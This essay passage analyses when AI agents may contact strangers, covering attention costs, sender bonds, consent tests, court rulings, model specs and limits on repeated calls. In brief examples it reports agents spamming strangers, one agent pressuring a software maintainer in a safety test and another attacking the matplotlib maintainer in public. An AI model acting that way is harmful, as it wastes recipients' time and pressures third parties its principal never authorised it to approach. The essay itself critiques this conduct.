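Tailored messages need a separate calculation because far more people respond to them. The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons* gives figures from Belkins, a company that contacts potential customers on behalf of other businesses. Belkins sent more than 7.5 million cold emails in 2025 and got replies to 0.45% of them, or about one in 222. If each email takes 30 seconds to read and dismiss, recipients spend nearly two hours in total for every reply, and almost all of that time is spent by people who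 were not interested. At $25 an hour, it is worth about $46.

Whether $46 of strangers' time per reply is too much depends on what the sender is selling. The iLands agents asked around $25 a job, so even if every reply had led to a sale, they would have taken almost two dollars of strangers' time for each dollar earned. A company whose replies are worth $1,000 each on average takes about five cents' worth per dollar. Spam's ratio of 100 to 1 therefore shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The costs could easily exceed the benefits when agents sell cheap services to strangers, but may not when they sell expensive products. Even then, the people who bear the costs get nothing for them.

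Belkins' reply rate also fell during the year, from 0.50% in the first half to 0.40% in the second. The Next Web article does not claim that AI caused this, but describes how it could. When messages are cheap to send, companies send more, recipients give each one less attention, and companies respond to the lower reply rate by sending still more. The article comes from inside the outreach business, which has an interest in selling more careful outreach but little reason to exaggerate how rarely people answer.

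### Counting the recipient before making contact

An agent could weigh these costs before each contact. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a rule for a computer that has to decide whether to interrupt its own user with a new message. The computer can't be sure what the user is doing, so it estimates the probability *p* of each state, such as concentrating or idle, and the cost *c* of an interruption in that state. In simplified form, it should interrupt when

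*expected loss from waiting* > *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

The same person receives the message and suffers the interruption, so it is enough to compare the two sides. When an agent phones a roofer, the homeowner gets most of the benefit and the roofer bears the cost. Let *G* be the homeowner's expected gain from the call and *S* the cost of placing it. An agent that cares only about its principal calls whenever *G* > *S*. To count the roofer too, it needs the roofer's expected gain *R* and attention cost *A*, where *A* is the sum on the right-hand side above. It should then call only when

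*G* + *R* > *S* + *A*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a roofer takes 15 minutes to handle a request and work out a price if he is in his office, and 25 if he has to come down from a roof to answer. If both are equally likely, the average is 20 minutes, which costs him $20 if his time is worth $60 an hour. Each call costs the homeowner 25 cents. Quotes for this job are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000, and the homeowner takes the lowest.

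The first call is easy to justify because without it the roof keeps leaking, and a roofer who advertises for such requests gets a good chance of a job in exchange for 20 minutes. After that, *R* adds nothing to the total. The homeowner will hire only one roofer however many the agent calls, so giving another roofer a chance of work reduces the others' chances by the same amount.

The homeowner's gain from further calls shrinks quickly. The lowest of *n* quotes is on average $1,000 + $1,000/(*n* + 1), so the *n*th quote saves $1,000/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

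| Quote | Average extra saving | Cost to homeowner | Cost to roofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $167 | $0.25 | $20 |
| 3rd | $83 | $0.25 | $20 |
| 6th | $24 | $0.25 | $20 |
| 7th | $18 | $0.25 | $20 |
| 9th | $11 | $0.25 | $20 |

An agent that counts the roofers' time stops after six quotes. One that counts only the homeowner's costs would call up to 62 roofers, so it calls all twelve in the area, including the two commercial firms and the retired man. These three would never give a quote, so *G* is zero for them, and an agent that gives their attention any weight would not call them.

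If a fourth quote would save someone $50, but they stop after phoning three roofers, they are acting as if another call would be at least as much bother as $50 is worth. This reluctance has saved roofers time, even when the callers never considered them.

Six quotes are probably too many. Some of the difference between quotes comes from how much profit each roofer hopes to make, and that part of a lower price just moves money from the roofer to the homeowner. If profit explains half of the difference, the agent should stop after four quotes.

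Now suppose that 2,000 homeowners in the area need a repair each year, and each homeowner's agent calls all nine roofers who do this work. Each roofer spends 667 hours a year on quotes, about a third of his working time, and wins 222 jobs on average. Roofers have to recover the cost of that time, presumably by charging more. The price of each repair then has to cover nine quotes, at $180, instead of six, at $120. The last three quotes save each homeowner $43 but add $60 to the price. An agent that stopped at six on its own would lose its homeowner the $43 without noticeably lowering anyone's prices, so all the agents keep calling.

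Unwanted calls could also lead people to miss the ones that matter most. Roofers who get too many enquiries may stop answering unknown numbers, and then a homeowner can't reach any of them. Sloan makes the same complaint about email, where fake personal letters make it harder for sincere creators to get anyone's attention.

A formula like this is only as reliable as its estimates. An agent that overrates its own messages, as agents in the AI Village often did, will conclude that almost any message is justified. So it would be unwise to rely on the agent's own estimate of *R*, particularly when the recipient is a stranger who has shown no interest.

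### Making senders pay

If sending a message burdened the sender as much as it burdens the recipient, the agent's self-interested rule would solve the problem. Computer scientists and economists have suggested several ways to place an equal burden on the sender.

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before sending each email, based on the message, the recipient and the date. The puzzle would take some time to solve, but the answer could be checked almost instantly. Someone who sends ten emails a day would not notice the delay, while a bulk mailer would need many more computers.

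Laurie and Clayton replied in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers have plenty of computing power because they hijack other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton calculated that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. Liu and Camp (2006) answered that the difficulty could depend on the sender's reputation, so that trusted senders get easy puzzles. That could work, but it needs a reputation system that can already tell good senders from bad ones, and such a system could block the bad ones without using puzzles.

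Requiring senders to solve a computing puzzle before each email would make no difference to AI agents. A few seconds of ordinary computing costs a tiny fraction of a cent, while an email from an AI Village agent already costs about 25 cents to produce. The puzzle also wouldn't compensate recipients, because its solution is worthless to them.

*Selling Interrupt Rights* (Fahlman, 2002) proposes that strangers should have to offer a fee to the person they call or email. The recipient would set the fee and could waive it if the contact turned out to be welcome. Calls and emails from people the recipient knows would be accepted as usual. A busy surgeon could ask for $20 and a lonely pensioner for nothing. This suits attention well because its value differs so much between people, and each recipient knows what to charge better than any regulator or agent does.

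Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash developed a similar idea into a refundable bond in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). An unknown sender deposits a sum with a third party, and the recipient decides after reading the message whether to keep the money. The sender often has better information than any filter about whether the message is worth reading, and the bond gives the sender a reason to act on it. In their model, the bond can do better than a filter that makes no mistakes.

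Suppose Kgomo's inbox requires a $2 bond, and an iLands agent wants to offer a $25 memo. If 0.45% of recipients reply and all of them buy, the agent earns an average of 11 cents per email. If recipients of such pitches keep the bond four times out of five, it loses an average of $1.60 per email in forfeited bonds, so it shouldn't write. Even a 15-cent bond would be enough to deter it. If a homeowner's agent writes to roofers who want work, and one in twenty keeps the $2 bond, the expected loss is only 10 cents per email, so the agent goes ahead.

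But the bond would not stop the same agent from asking the seventh, eighth and ninth roofers for quotes, because each would welcome the enquiry and return the money. Roofers who get too many sincere enquiries would do better to charge for quotes.

Belgroun and colleagues propose a Pigouvian tax on capturing attention, meaning that whoever causes the harm pays for it. They argue that attention is a commons, like a shared pasture, because only one thing can use it at a time and it is hard to keep others out. Their target is social media and other platforms that hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers. The commons argument also applies to agents that contact strangers, but their evidence of harm does not, because most of the harms they list come from long hours in front of screens. As with other taxes, the money would go to the state, so the person an agent interrupted would get none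 of it directly.

### Objections to charging

The most serious objection is that prices favour the rich. A $2 bond is trivial for a firm selling $10,000 contracts, but it is a lot for a student in a poor country who wants to ask a professor a question. Supporters can reply that a reasonable professor would return the money, and that professors could let students write for free. This is only partly convincing, because the student must still risk losing the money if a stranger decides not to return it, and agents would have a reason to pretend to belong to any group that can write for free.

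Recipients could abuse the system too. Someone might keep every bond, or even invite messages to collect more bonds. Senders would learn to avoid such people, but only if they could identify them.

Bonds would also be hard to get adopted. The first person to demand one would lose mostly honest mail, because almost no one has a way to pay it, and senders have no reason to set one up while so few people demand bonds. More than twenty years after these proposals, ordinary email still lets strangers write for free. Digitopoly suggests that the cost of spam, somewhere between $8 billion and $20 billion a year, is the price of a system in which strangers can write to you, and raises the possibility that a closed circle of contacts would be better. A closed circle would have kept the thank-you note from reaching Pike, but it would also keep out the student.

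A charge for unsolicited contact could be easier to adopt for agents than for email in one respect. Email has millions of independent senders, while a single company may run tens of thousands of agents and already handle their money. That company could collect the charge and pay the recipients without waiting for everyone else to join.

iLands had most of what it needed for this, since its agents paid for their own activity in tokens. If cost alone were a good brake, these agents should have been careful about writing to strangers. Instead, Jeff Sebo received roughly 40 emails in a week. The average agent needed only about 23 cents a day, so a single $25 sale could keep it going for more than three months. With such a low cost of living, a long series of failed pitches was affordable as long as one eventually succeeded.

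The charge also gave the agents a reason to write, because they needed income. None of the tokens went to the recipients, so a pitch that wasted a minute of Sebo's time cost the agent no more than one that wasted a second. There was no controlled comparison, and the AI Village's agents wrote to strangers without having budgets. But the iLands case is a reason to doubt that agents will hold back just because their computing costs money.

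Charging agents for contact itself would change their incentives. If iLands required a deposit of 2,000 tokens, or $2, for each email to a stranger, and paid it to recipients who did not want the email, an agent that started with 3,000 tokens could cover only one deposit at a time. The 40 emails to Sebo would have required $80 in deposits, which he could have kept.

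## When may an agent contact someone who did not invite it?

The homeowner with the leaking roof may need to know what went wrong as well as get quotes. To find out, the agent could phone a roofer's business line, email the previous owner at a private address to ask how old the roof is, write to a scholar whose paper explains why that make of tile cracks, and ask a town hall official for the building permit. Suppose it contacts each of them once, politely, and says it is an AI.

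Simon Willison wants a human to decide whether to take a stranger's time. The AI Village's staff ask whether the recipient would get substantial value. Others might let an agent do whatever its principal could properly do in person, or insist that the recipient consent beforehand. These tests disagree about most of the homeowner's contacts:

| Test | Roofer's business line | Previous owner's private address | Scholar asked about a paper | Official asked for a record |
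|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides | If the homeowner approves | If the homeowner approves | If the homeowner approves | If the homeowner approves |
| Substantial value to the recipient | Yes, if he wants work | No | Perhaps | No |
| What the principal could do in person | Yes | Yes, once | Yes | Yes |
| Prior consent | Yes, he advertises the line | No | Depends on the question | Yes, the office takes requests |

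### Leaving the decision to a human

Willison wrote that taking time out of a stranger's day "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement", and that true agency is the one thing AI agents can never have. The rule doesn't depend on the claim about agency, because a person who chose to disturb a stranger can explain the choice and feel bad about it, and the stranger knows whom to blame.

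It is less clear how much of the decision the human has to make. A homeowner who tells an agent to phone roofers has decided to take up some roofers' time but has not chosen which roofers. The Village's staff asked for acts of kindness, and the agents chose the recipients and the wording. Willison presumably wants a person to read each email.

Human review could work at scale if users reviewed their own agents' emails. If each of iLands' 77,508 active agents wanted to send one email a day, and each review took 30 seconds, the company would need about 80 full-time reviewers, but each user would need only half a minute a day. A tailored email may also take its recipient about half a minute, so the sender would spend about as much time on it as the recipient. Dwork and Naor hoped to slow down bulk mailers with computing puzzles. Human review would do this better, because an agent can't speed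 it up by renting more processors.

This works only if people read what they approve. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that asking for confirmation of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user could also approve fifty emails with one click. Even when a person does decide, the decision may still be inconsiderate, since people chose to send the junk mail and make the sales calls of the last century. Willison's test gives the same answer in all four cases because it covers only who decides, not what they should decide.

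Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, compares agents with dogs in public places. The comparison suggests a looser version of Willison's rule. Owners don't approve each step a dog takes, but they answer for what it does, and by custom they let it off the lead only if it comes when called. By that standard, an agent with a good record could phone roofers unsupervised, while one that ignores refusals would need a person to check every message. Dog owners also keep to places where people expect dogs, and a private inbox is more like a stranger's back garden than a park. The comparison works less well when an agent contacts twelve roofers at once, because a dog bothers only one person at a time. A dog's owner can also usually see when someone backs away, but the homeowner doesn't see how the roofers react.

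Kgomo proposes that an agent approaching a stranger should disclose that it is an agent, whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. Kgomo wants recipients to be able to verify all this, which an email signature doesn't allow. Such disclosure would have spared Henry Shevlin most of a month of not knowing who was behind the email he received. It wouldn't reduce the number of emails, but it seems the least a stranger can reasonably ask for.

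### Substantial value to the recipient

The AI Village's staff approve a message to a real person only if it should provide "substantial value to the human recipient", as Binksmith puts it. This test leaves out the principal's gain *G* from the earlier inequality and requires the recipient's gain *R* to be large by itself. That suits an experiment, because no principal is left with an unsolved problem if the staff say no.

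A rule that lets an agent contact people only when they would benefit is too strict for ordinary needs. An official gains nothing from a request for a building permit, but answering it is part of the job. Someone who has sold a house gains nothing from a question about its roof, but most people would forgive a single email. A reporter's questions about missing money may even harm the minister who receives them, yet the reporter has a legitimate reason to ask.

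Binksmith does not explain why agents so often overrate their messages. Part of the reason may be that few of the people an agent considers want to hear from it, so even a low error rate produces many unwanted emails. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 strangers, 20 of whom would be glad to hear from it, and judges each one correctly nine times out of ten. It writes to 18 of the 20, and also to 98 of the other 980, so about five in six of its emails go to people who don't want them. To get that down to half, it would have to misjudge fewer than one in fifty of the people who don't want to hear from it. Human senders make the same mistakes, but someone who writes only ten letters usually has some reason to choose those ten people.

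An agent also doesn't know what else is in the recipient's inbox. The fortieth email about AI welfare was surely worth less to Jeff Sebo than the first, even if it was just as well written. The replies an agent gets may also mislead it, because people who dislike a message can delete it without replying, and the agent can't tell them from people who never saw it.

The value of some messages depends on who sends them. Willison thinks thank-you notes from AI systems can't possibly feel meaningful, and compares the Pike email to a widely disliked Google advertisement in which the Gemini model helped a child write to their hero. GPT-5.2's note to the Carpentries was gracious, and the same words from a former student might have meant a lot to somebody. An agent that judges only the text will miss this difference. That is another reason for somebody else to apply the test, preferably somebody who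 doesn't profit from the message.

### What the principal could do in person

A simpler idea is that an agent is like a car or a secretary, and the homeowner may do through it whatever they could properly do themselves. This rule is sensible for a single contact. The homeowner may ask a roofer for a quote, a scholar about a paper, an official for a record and a previous owner about the roof, so the agent may too. Neither the homeowner nor the agent may call these people at five in the morning or pretend to be someone else.

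Problems start when an agent contacts a thousand times as many people. If one homeowner's agent writes to 1,000 previous owners of similar houses, the test can still apply, because no one could question a thousand strangers in person, and anyone who tried would soon get a bad reputation.

The custom that lets people write to strangers works much less well when a thousand times as many of them write to the same person. Suppose 5,000 readers have a question about a scholar's paper. If one in a thousand writes, the scholar gets five emails and, at ten minutes each, can answer them in 50 minutes. If every reader has an agent that writes for them, the scholar gets 5,000 emails, which would take about 833 hours to answer, or 21 working weeks. Each reader is doing something that was proper when people wrote their own emails, but it was proper partly because so few people bothered to.

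American judges have faced this problem in privacy law. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. Officers may follow a car on public roads, but doing so for a month took so many officers that nobody had needed a rule against it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three colleagues, wrote that the greatest protections of privacy used to be "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", and concluded that tracking a car for that long was a search under the Constitution. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court found that people had a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled criminal records, even though much of the information was already public in scattered courthouse files.

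Both cases concern what the government may collect or release, so they don't bind a homeowner's agent, but their reasoning also applies to contacting people. Claude Opus 4.5 got Rob Pike's email address from a public code change. Anyone could have found it there, but until recently the effort of looking kept most people from emailing him. That an address was public is therefore a weaker defence for an agent than for a person who looked it up by hand.

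To fix the in-person test, an agent can ask whether the contact would still be proper if every agent in the same position made it. Before writing to the scholar, the agent should read the paper and look for an existing answer online. It should write only if the homeowner really needs to know something it couldn't find there. That would probably eliminate most of the 5,000 questions. The agent can't tell how many others are about to write, though, so operators must take much of the responsibility for the volume of messages.

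### Prior consent and the doorstep

Requiring prior consent would address volume directly, since 5,000 agents would need 5,000 permissions. It also fits how people who fight spam think. Kgomo cites Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and defines it as unsolicited bulk email. Useful content doesn't exempt a message under this definition, but an email must be both unsolicited and bulk to count, so a single unsolicited email isn't spam. Kgomo points out that someone who receives one tailored message can't tell whether it is part of a campaign.

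An agent can't get a stranger's consent before contacting them, because asking for it is already a contact. A rule that requires prior consent therefore has to count published invitations as consent. A roofer who advertises a phone number and a records office both clearly invite contact. Scholarly papers usually name a corresponding author and give an address for questions about the work. The agent may ask that author about the cracked tiles in the paper, but asking them to diagnose the homeowner's roof for free would go beyond the invitation.

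Senders benefit from reading invitations broadly. Kgomo describes how the founder of DB Pro, a software product, posted on the forum Hacker News and got emails from two agents. One offered competitor research for $20, and the other used a public comment about a discount as an opening for its own pitch.

The US Supreme Court has weighed consent against the freedom to approach strangers in several cases about door-to-door callers. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), it struck down an Ohio steel town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. Many residents worked nights and slept during the day, so the town had reason to want quiet. Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone from house to house with invitations to a religious meeting. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such visits were essential to "the poorly financed causes of little people", and that each household should decide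 for itself whether to receive them. The town could still punish callers who ignored a sign telling them to stay away.

In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana city's rule that door-to-door salesmen needed an invitation first, ruling against a man who sold magazine subscriptions. But in *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going to private homes to promote a cause. The Court thought residents were protected well enough because they could put up a "No Solicitation" sign and refuse to talk to visitors.

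These rulings concern what governments may forbid, not how a considerate person would behave. The judges also had in mind callers on foot. A missionary can visit perhaps a few dozen homes in an afternoon, so even a householder who answers the door to every caller has time left over. The idea of a sign still suits agents fairly well. An agent can read a website's contact policy in a second, as Valdris did with EN World's, so it has less excuse than a human salesman for not checking.

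### Who would lose if strangers could not write

A strict consent rule would be hardest on people who have something to say but no connections. Established firms can advertise, and well-connected graduates can ask a friend for an introduction. A new roofer, or an applicant writing to an employer that hasn't advertised a job, has to approach strangers. Agents could help such people more than anyone, because they can help someone who writes badly or in a second language produce a competent letter. But they would also help everyone else, so an employer who used to be impressed by an unprompted letter may get 400 of them and read none.

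Journalists can't limit themselves to people who agree to be contacted either, since the people they most need to question would refuse. This is a good argument for letting reporters use agents to find documents and arrange interviews. It is weaker for agents that call themselves reporters, since people put up with journalists partly because an editor is accountable for them. Kgomo discusses an email from one such agent, called Sam Ellis, which wrote to Toby Ord about agents that ask researchers for help or money. It offered to route the conversation through a human, which Kgomo considered useful.

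Citizens have a constitutional right to petition the US government, and nobody needs permission to write to an official. But the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that officials don't have to listen or respond. The danger with agents is that letters will no longer show how many people care about an issue. An official who receives 5,000 differently worded letters about a bus route can't tell whether they came from 5,000 concerned people or from five people's agents. Requests for records are open to similar abuse, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act already lets authorities refuse vexatious ones.

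Some people need help making contact. Someone who stammers or dreads the phone may put off calling a roofer until the damage is serious. Many deaf people phone businesses through relay services, in which an operator reads out what they type, and businesses sometimes hang up because they think it is a sales call. If receptionists learn to hang up on every artificial voice, people who need this help will be among the first harmed.

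Some companies already waste their customers' time. A firm that keeps people on hold for forty minutes has decided that their time is worth less than another employee's wages. OpenAI advertises dots as giving users "more time and attention" for what they care about, and when users gain that time because an agent waits on hold for them, it is hard to feel sorry for the company. A firm that owes someone a refund can't fairly complain about an agent's third reminder. But the employee who answers the phone didn't design the queue and deserves the same courtesy as the roofer.

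### The right to refuse

Sending another message after a refusal is much harder to justify than sending a first one. The leading American decision is *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970). Congress had let householders who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative obtain an order making the sender stop. The householder alone judged what was provocative, and Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that someone could use the law to block a dry-goods catalogue. Mailing businesses argued that the law violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate must "stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

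Under *Rowan*, householders didn't have to give a good reason, and senders couldn't override a refusal by showing that their mail was worth reading. This is the opposite of the value test, and it is the better rule, because an agent that overrates its messages will also overrate its reasons for ignoring a "no". The order also covered the sender's agents, and the sender had to delete the householder's name from every mailing list it controlled. If the same applied to AI agents, Heifer's refusal of one Claude model would have covered every Claude model.

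But *Rowan* let every sender contact a recipient once before the recipient could refuse. In 1970 the price of printing and postage limited how many senders would do so. A right to refuse each sender separately does little to help someone like Sebo, who has thousands of possible senders, so recipients also need a way to refuse in advance, such as a sign that every agent checks.

Some people's refusals can't be final because they have a duty to the public. An official who owes the public a record can't end the matter by saying no, and a reporter may have to go back to a politician before publishing an accusation. The previous owner of a house has no duty to discuss its roof, and neither does a roofer who doesn't want the job, so their refusals are final.

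Combining the tests works better than choosing one of them. An agent can reasonably phone the roofer or write to the records office on its own, because both opened a channel for that purpose. It should write to the scholar only with a question it couldn't answer by reading. The homeowner should decide whether to email the previous owner and should put their own name on the email. If a private person says no, the homeowner shouldn't try again through another agent.

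### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both give their models some guidance about people the models don't work for. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues ask what an exemplary professional would do in Claude's position. One of the standards they list is "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". Their question is close to the in-person test, with the professional in place of the homeowner.

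Claude's constitution also says that Claude should adjust for the ways it differs from a human professional. For example, it works at a massive scale, and copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. These two differences describe the roofers' problem after the hailstorm well, but the constitution doesn't apply them to recipients' time. It also leaves open whether an unwanted phone call counts as harm, and how often Claude may write to someone who doesn't answer. Claude has to decide these questions while taking into account Anthropic's view that being unhelpful has real downsides.

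In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed sending emails as a side effect and asked models to favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users". If a user was having difficulties with a peer, the model could offer advice but must never message the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI also suggested recording what a user had authorised in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. The form had no field for the number of people the agent might contact, so any such limit would have had to go under additional details.

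OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 so that models could use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the two versions, reports that a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This rule bears directly on unsolicited contact.

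"Get me some quotes" is not specific permission to pester anyone. "Phone every roofer in the county until one agrees to come today" might be, but only the homeowner has authorised those calls, and the roofers haven't consented to them. The rule also works only where norms exist, and the norms for agents that phone roofers are still unsettled. Examples could have helped here, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

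The revision also moved the principle on side effects from root level, where it stood in August 2026 and no user could override it, to user level, where a user can override it by saying so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Another instruction stayed at root level. Unless explicitly told otherwise, models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. That could matter to people like the software maintainer whom an agent pressured during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction that models must not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not email a stranger can't have another agent do it.

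OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A model that followed this would not decide to thank programmers just because it seemed nice. It might still have written to Rob Pike, because the Village's staff had told the agents to be kind to people. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

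## When should an agent write or call, how often, and when should it stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI leave it to the agent to decide what time to call a roofer and how long to wait before trying again. Telemarketing law, debt-collection law and survey research all have numerical limits it could borrow. But lawmakers set their limits to stop abuse, and survey researchers set theirs to get as many answers as their budgets allowed. To be considerate to strangers, an agent will often have to stop sooner.

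### Choosing the hour

Telemarketers in the United States may call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time, according to ActiveProspect, a marketing software company. Some states are stricter, including Florida, where calls must stop at 8 p.m., according to Reflekt Legal, which sells AI callers to law firms. In 2023, France limited sales calls to weekdays, from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m.

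These rules stop callers from waking most people, but a legal call can still come at a bad time. A restaurant is open but very busy at half past twelve, and the night workers in Struthers were asleep at noon. An agent should look up the recipient's opening hours and treat the legal window only as an outer limit. For a private phone, the French hours seem a reasonable default, though no study supports those exact times.

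The agent may not know where the recipient is, since mobile numbers move with their owners. Under *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F, a debt collector with conflicting information about a person's location can comply by calling only at times that would be acceptable everywhere the person might be. If the area code suggests New York and the home address is in California, that leaves 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time. An agent can apply the same rule. If the person might be in Los Angeles, London or Tokyo, no hour falls between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in all three, so the agent should write instead.

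The hour matters less for email, because recipients can choose when to read it. The CFPB still applies the same window to collectors' emails, based on when the collector sends them. Some people's phones buzz for every message, and an agent loses almost nothing by holding an email until morning, so it should wait. The agent can also say the matter isn't urgent, which worked well in Giurge and Bohns's experiments.

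The day of the week on which an agent writes doesn't seem to affect the response rate much. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 758 randomised trials, and the few that compared Mondays with Fridays found no clear difference. An agent can therefore choose whichever day suits the recipient.

### Why the limit for debt collectors is too loose

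Regulation F also contains the best-known numerical limit on repeated calls. The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* presumes a violation if a collector calls someone about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to them about it. Evidence can overturn the presumption in either direction. A collector who stays within the limit but makes all seven calls on one day, or two within five minutes, may still be harassing the debtor.

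The limit applies to each debt separately, so a collector pursuing three debts can place 21 unanswered calls to the same person in a week and still benefit from the presumption.

Even seven calls would be far too many for a roofer. A debtor allegedly owes money, and the alternative to phone calls may be a lawsuit, but a roofer who doesn't pick up has done nothing to the homeowner. Debtors also usually have only a few collectors calling them, while a roofer could hear from a whole town. If two hundred homeowners' agents each called every roofing firm seven times in the week after the hailstorm, each firm would get 1,400 calls.

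The CFPB allows the same seven unanswered calls to someone who owes nothing but might know where the debtor is. Whether or not the person owes money, the limit marks the point at which the law starts to presume harassment, and an agent can be a nuisance well before that. The French rules of 2023 allowed four sales calls in 30 days. Sales calls are closer than debt collection to cold contact by agents, but four is still a lot for a stranger who hasn't answered the first two.

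Other parts of Regulation F suit agents better. A pause after a conversation makes sense, because the roofer already has the request and a second call could only hurry him. The CFPB also considers all channels together. In its example, a collector places seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several emails. Together these probably amount to harassment, even if neither the calls nor the emails would break the rules alone. An agent should likewise keep one count for each person, covering calls, texts and emails.

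### What another attempt brings in

Edwards and colleagues pooled 24 trials with 53,555 people and found that following up with people who hadn't returned a postal questionnaire multiplied the odds of a response by 1.33. If 20 people in 100 would have answered without a follow-up, about 25 would answer with one. The trials showed signs of bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

*Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* (Birkeland, Haakonsson and Möller, 2026) describes a health survey sent to Danish men through the government's digital mailbox, with one reminder after 14 days. In the first of two waves, 2,293 of 11,111 men completed the survey before the reminder and 1,102 afterwards. That is about five invitations for each early answer and eight reminders for each late one. Every man who hadn't answered got the reminder, so nobody knows how many would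 have answered late without it.

Later reminders bring in far fewer people. Millar, Mayer and colleagues (2024, *Factors associated with testing positive for SARS-CoV-2*) contacted healthcare workers at the University of Utah up to six times. The first email brought in 23.9% of them, a text message three days later raised this to 26.0%, and the full sequence brought the total to about a third. The sixth contact brought in three people, though judging by these percentages it must have gone to several hundred.

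In *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys* (Brtnikova, Crane and colleagues, 2018), nearly 20% of American doctors completed a survey after the first email, while the eighth reminder added one percentage point. The doctors had agreed in advance to take part in several surveys, but their response rate still fell by an average of 17 percentage points between the first survey and the last, about two years later. Changes of topic may explain some of the decline, but it is also what one would expect if frequent requests wear people out and make them less likely to answer whoever asks next.

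First calls are usually the most productive too. In *Assessing Repeated and Rescheduled Attempts in Random Digit Dial Surveys*, Bogicevic, Das and colleagues (2021) studied phone surveys in nine low- and middle-income countries, where interviewers could try each number between two and ten times. About three quarters of the completed interviews came from the first call. In an American survey reported in *Comparing methods of performing geographically targeted rural health surveillance*, interviewers made 60.9% of their contacts in the first round of calls, 27.5% in the second and 11.6% in the third.

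Persistence sometimes works for longer. In *Strategies for achieving a high response rate in a home interview survey*, researchers phoned women whose own doctors had written to them about the study. Only 16.7% of the women agreed on the first call, but the rate rose to 57.4% on the fourth before dropping to 7.9% and 3.8%. The doctors' letters probably helped, and a roofer contacted by a homeowner's agent gets no such introduction.

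Researchers disagree on when to stop calling. Bogicevic and colleagues cite studies from rich countries that recommend from four to fourteen calls. In a São Paulo survey for *Use of an Elevated Avenue for Leisure-Time Physical Activity by Adults*, callers gave up on a number after three tries at different times and on different days.

But survey researchers need answers from people who are hard to reach, because these people differ from the rest. In the nine countries, those who completed the interview on a later call were 5.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. The homeowner can hire another roofer if one doesn't answer, so the agent should give up on each roofer sooner than a survey researcher would. The scholar and the previous owner are harder to replace, which may justify a second try but hardly a fifth.

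Reminders are also more useful when the recipient has already agreed to something. *Commencement of and Retention in Web-Based Interventions* covers two trials of online health programmes, in which 40% to 86% of the participants who had not yet responded did so within five days of a first reminder. The roofer who promised a price by Friday is in a similar position, so a reminder is likely to work.

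Cold sales emails are at the other extreme. By the earlier estimate, each reply to Belkins takes nearly two hours of strangers' time. If follow-ups did about 60% as well as first emails, as in the Danish survey, each extra reply would take about three hours. Sales software companies often recommend long sequences of follow-ups, but their figures are weak evidence because they profit when customers send more, and because a count of replies can include refusals and people who would have answered anyway.

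Even the good studies measure responses but not how many people each reminder annoyed. They can therefore show when another message has become nearly useless to the sender, but recipients may well be annoyed before then.

### Which channels intrude most

The least intrusive way to make a request is through a form that the recipient set up for it. Next comes an email, then a text message, which usually makes a phone buzz. Calls are more intrusive because they need an answer at once, and a call to a personal mobile is worse than one to a business line because it can interrupt someone anywhere. Involving other people is worse still, whether the agent calls the recipient's boss or attacks the recipient in public, as one agent did to the matplotlib maintainer. This order is a judgement based on how much choice recipients have about when to respond and how many other people get involved.

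*Recruitment using mobile telephones in an Irish general population sexual health survey* also argues for more restraint with mobiles, because a mobile belongs to one person while a household shares a landline. The survey team stopped after dialling a mobile eight times or speaking to its owner three times, and the change seemed to reduce irritation.

Phoning people who ignore an agent's messages may bring some extra replies, but there is little sign that it works better than sending a second written message. Edwards and colleagues pooled eight trials and found that following up by phone worked no better than following up by post. In four small trials, however, adding a phone reminder to a postal one multiplied the odds of a response by 1.63.

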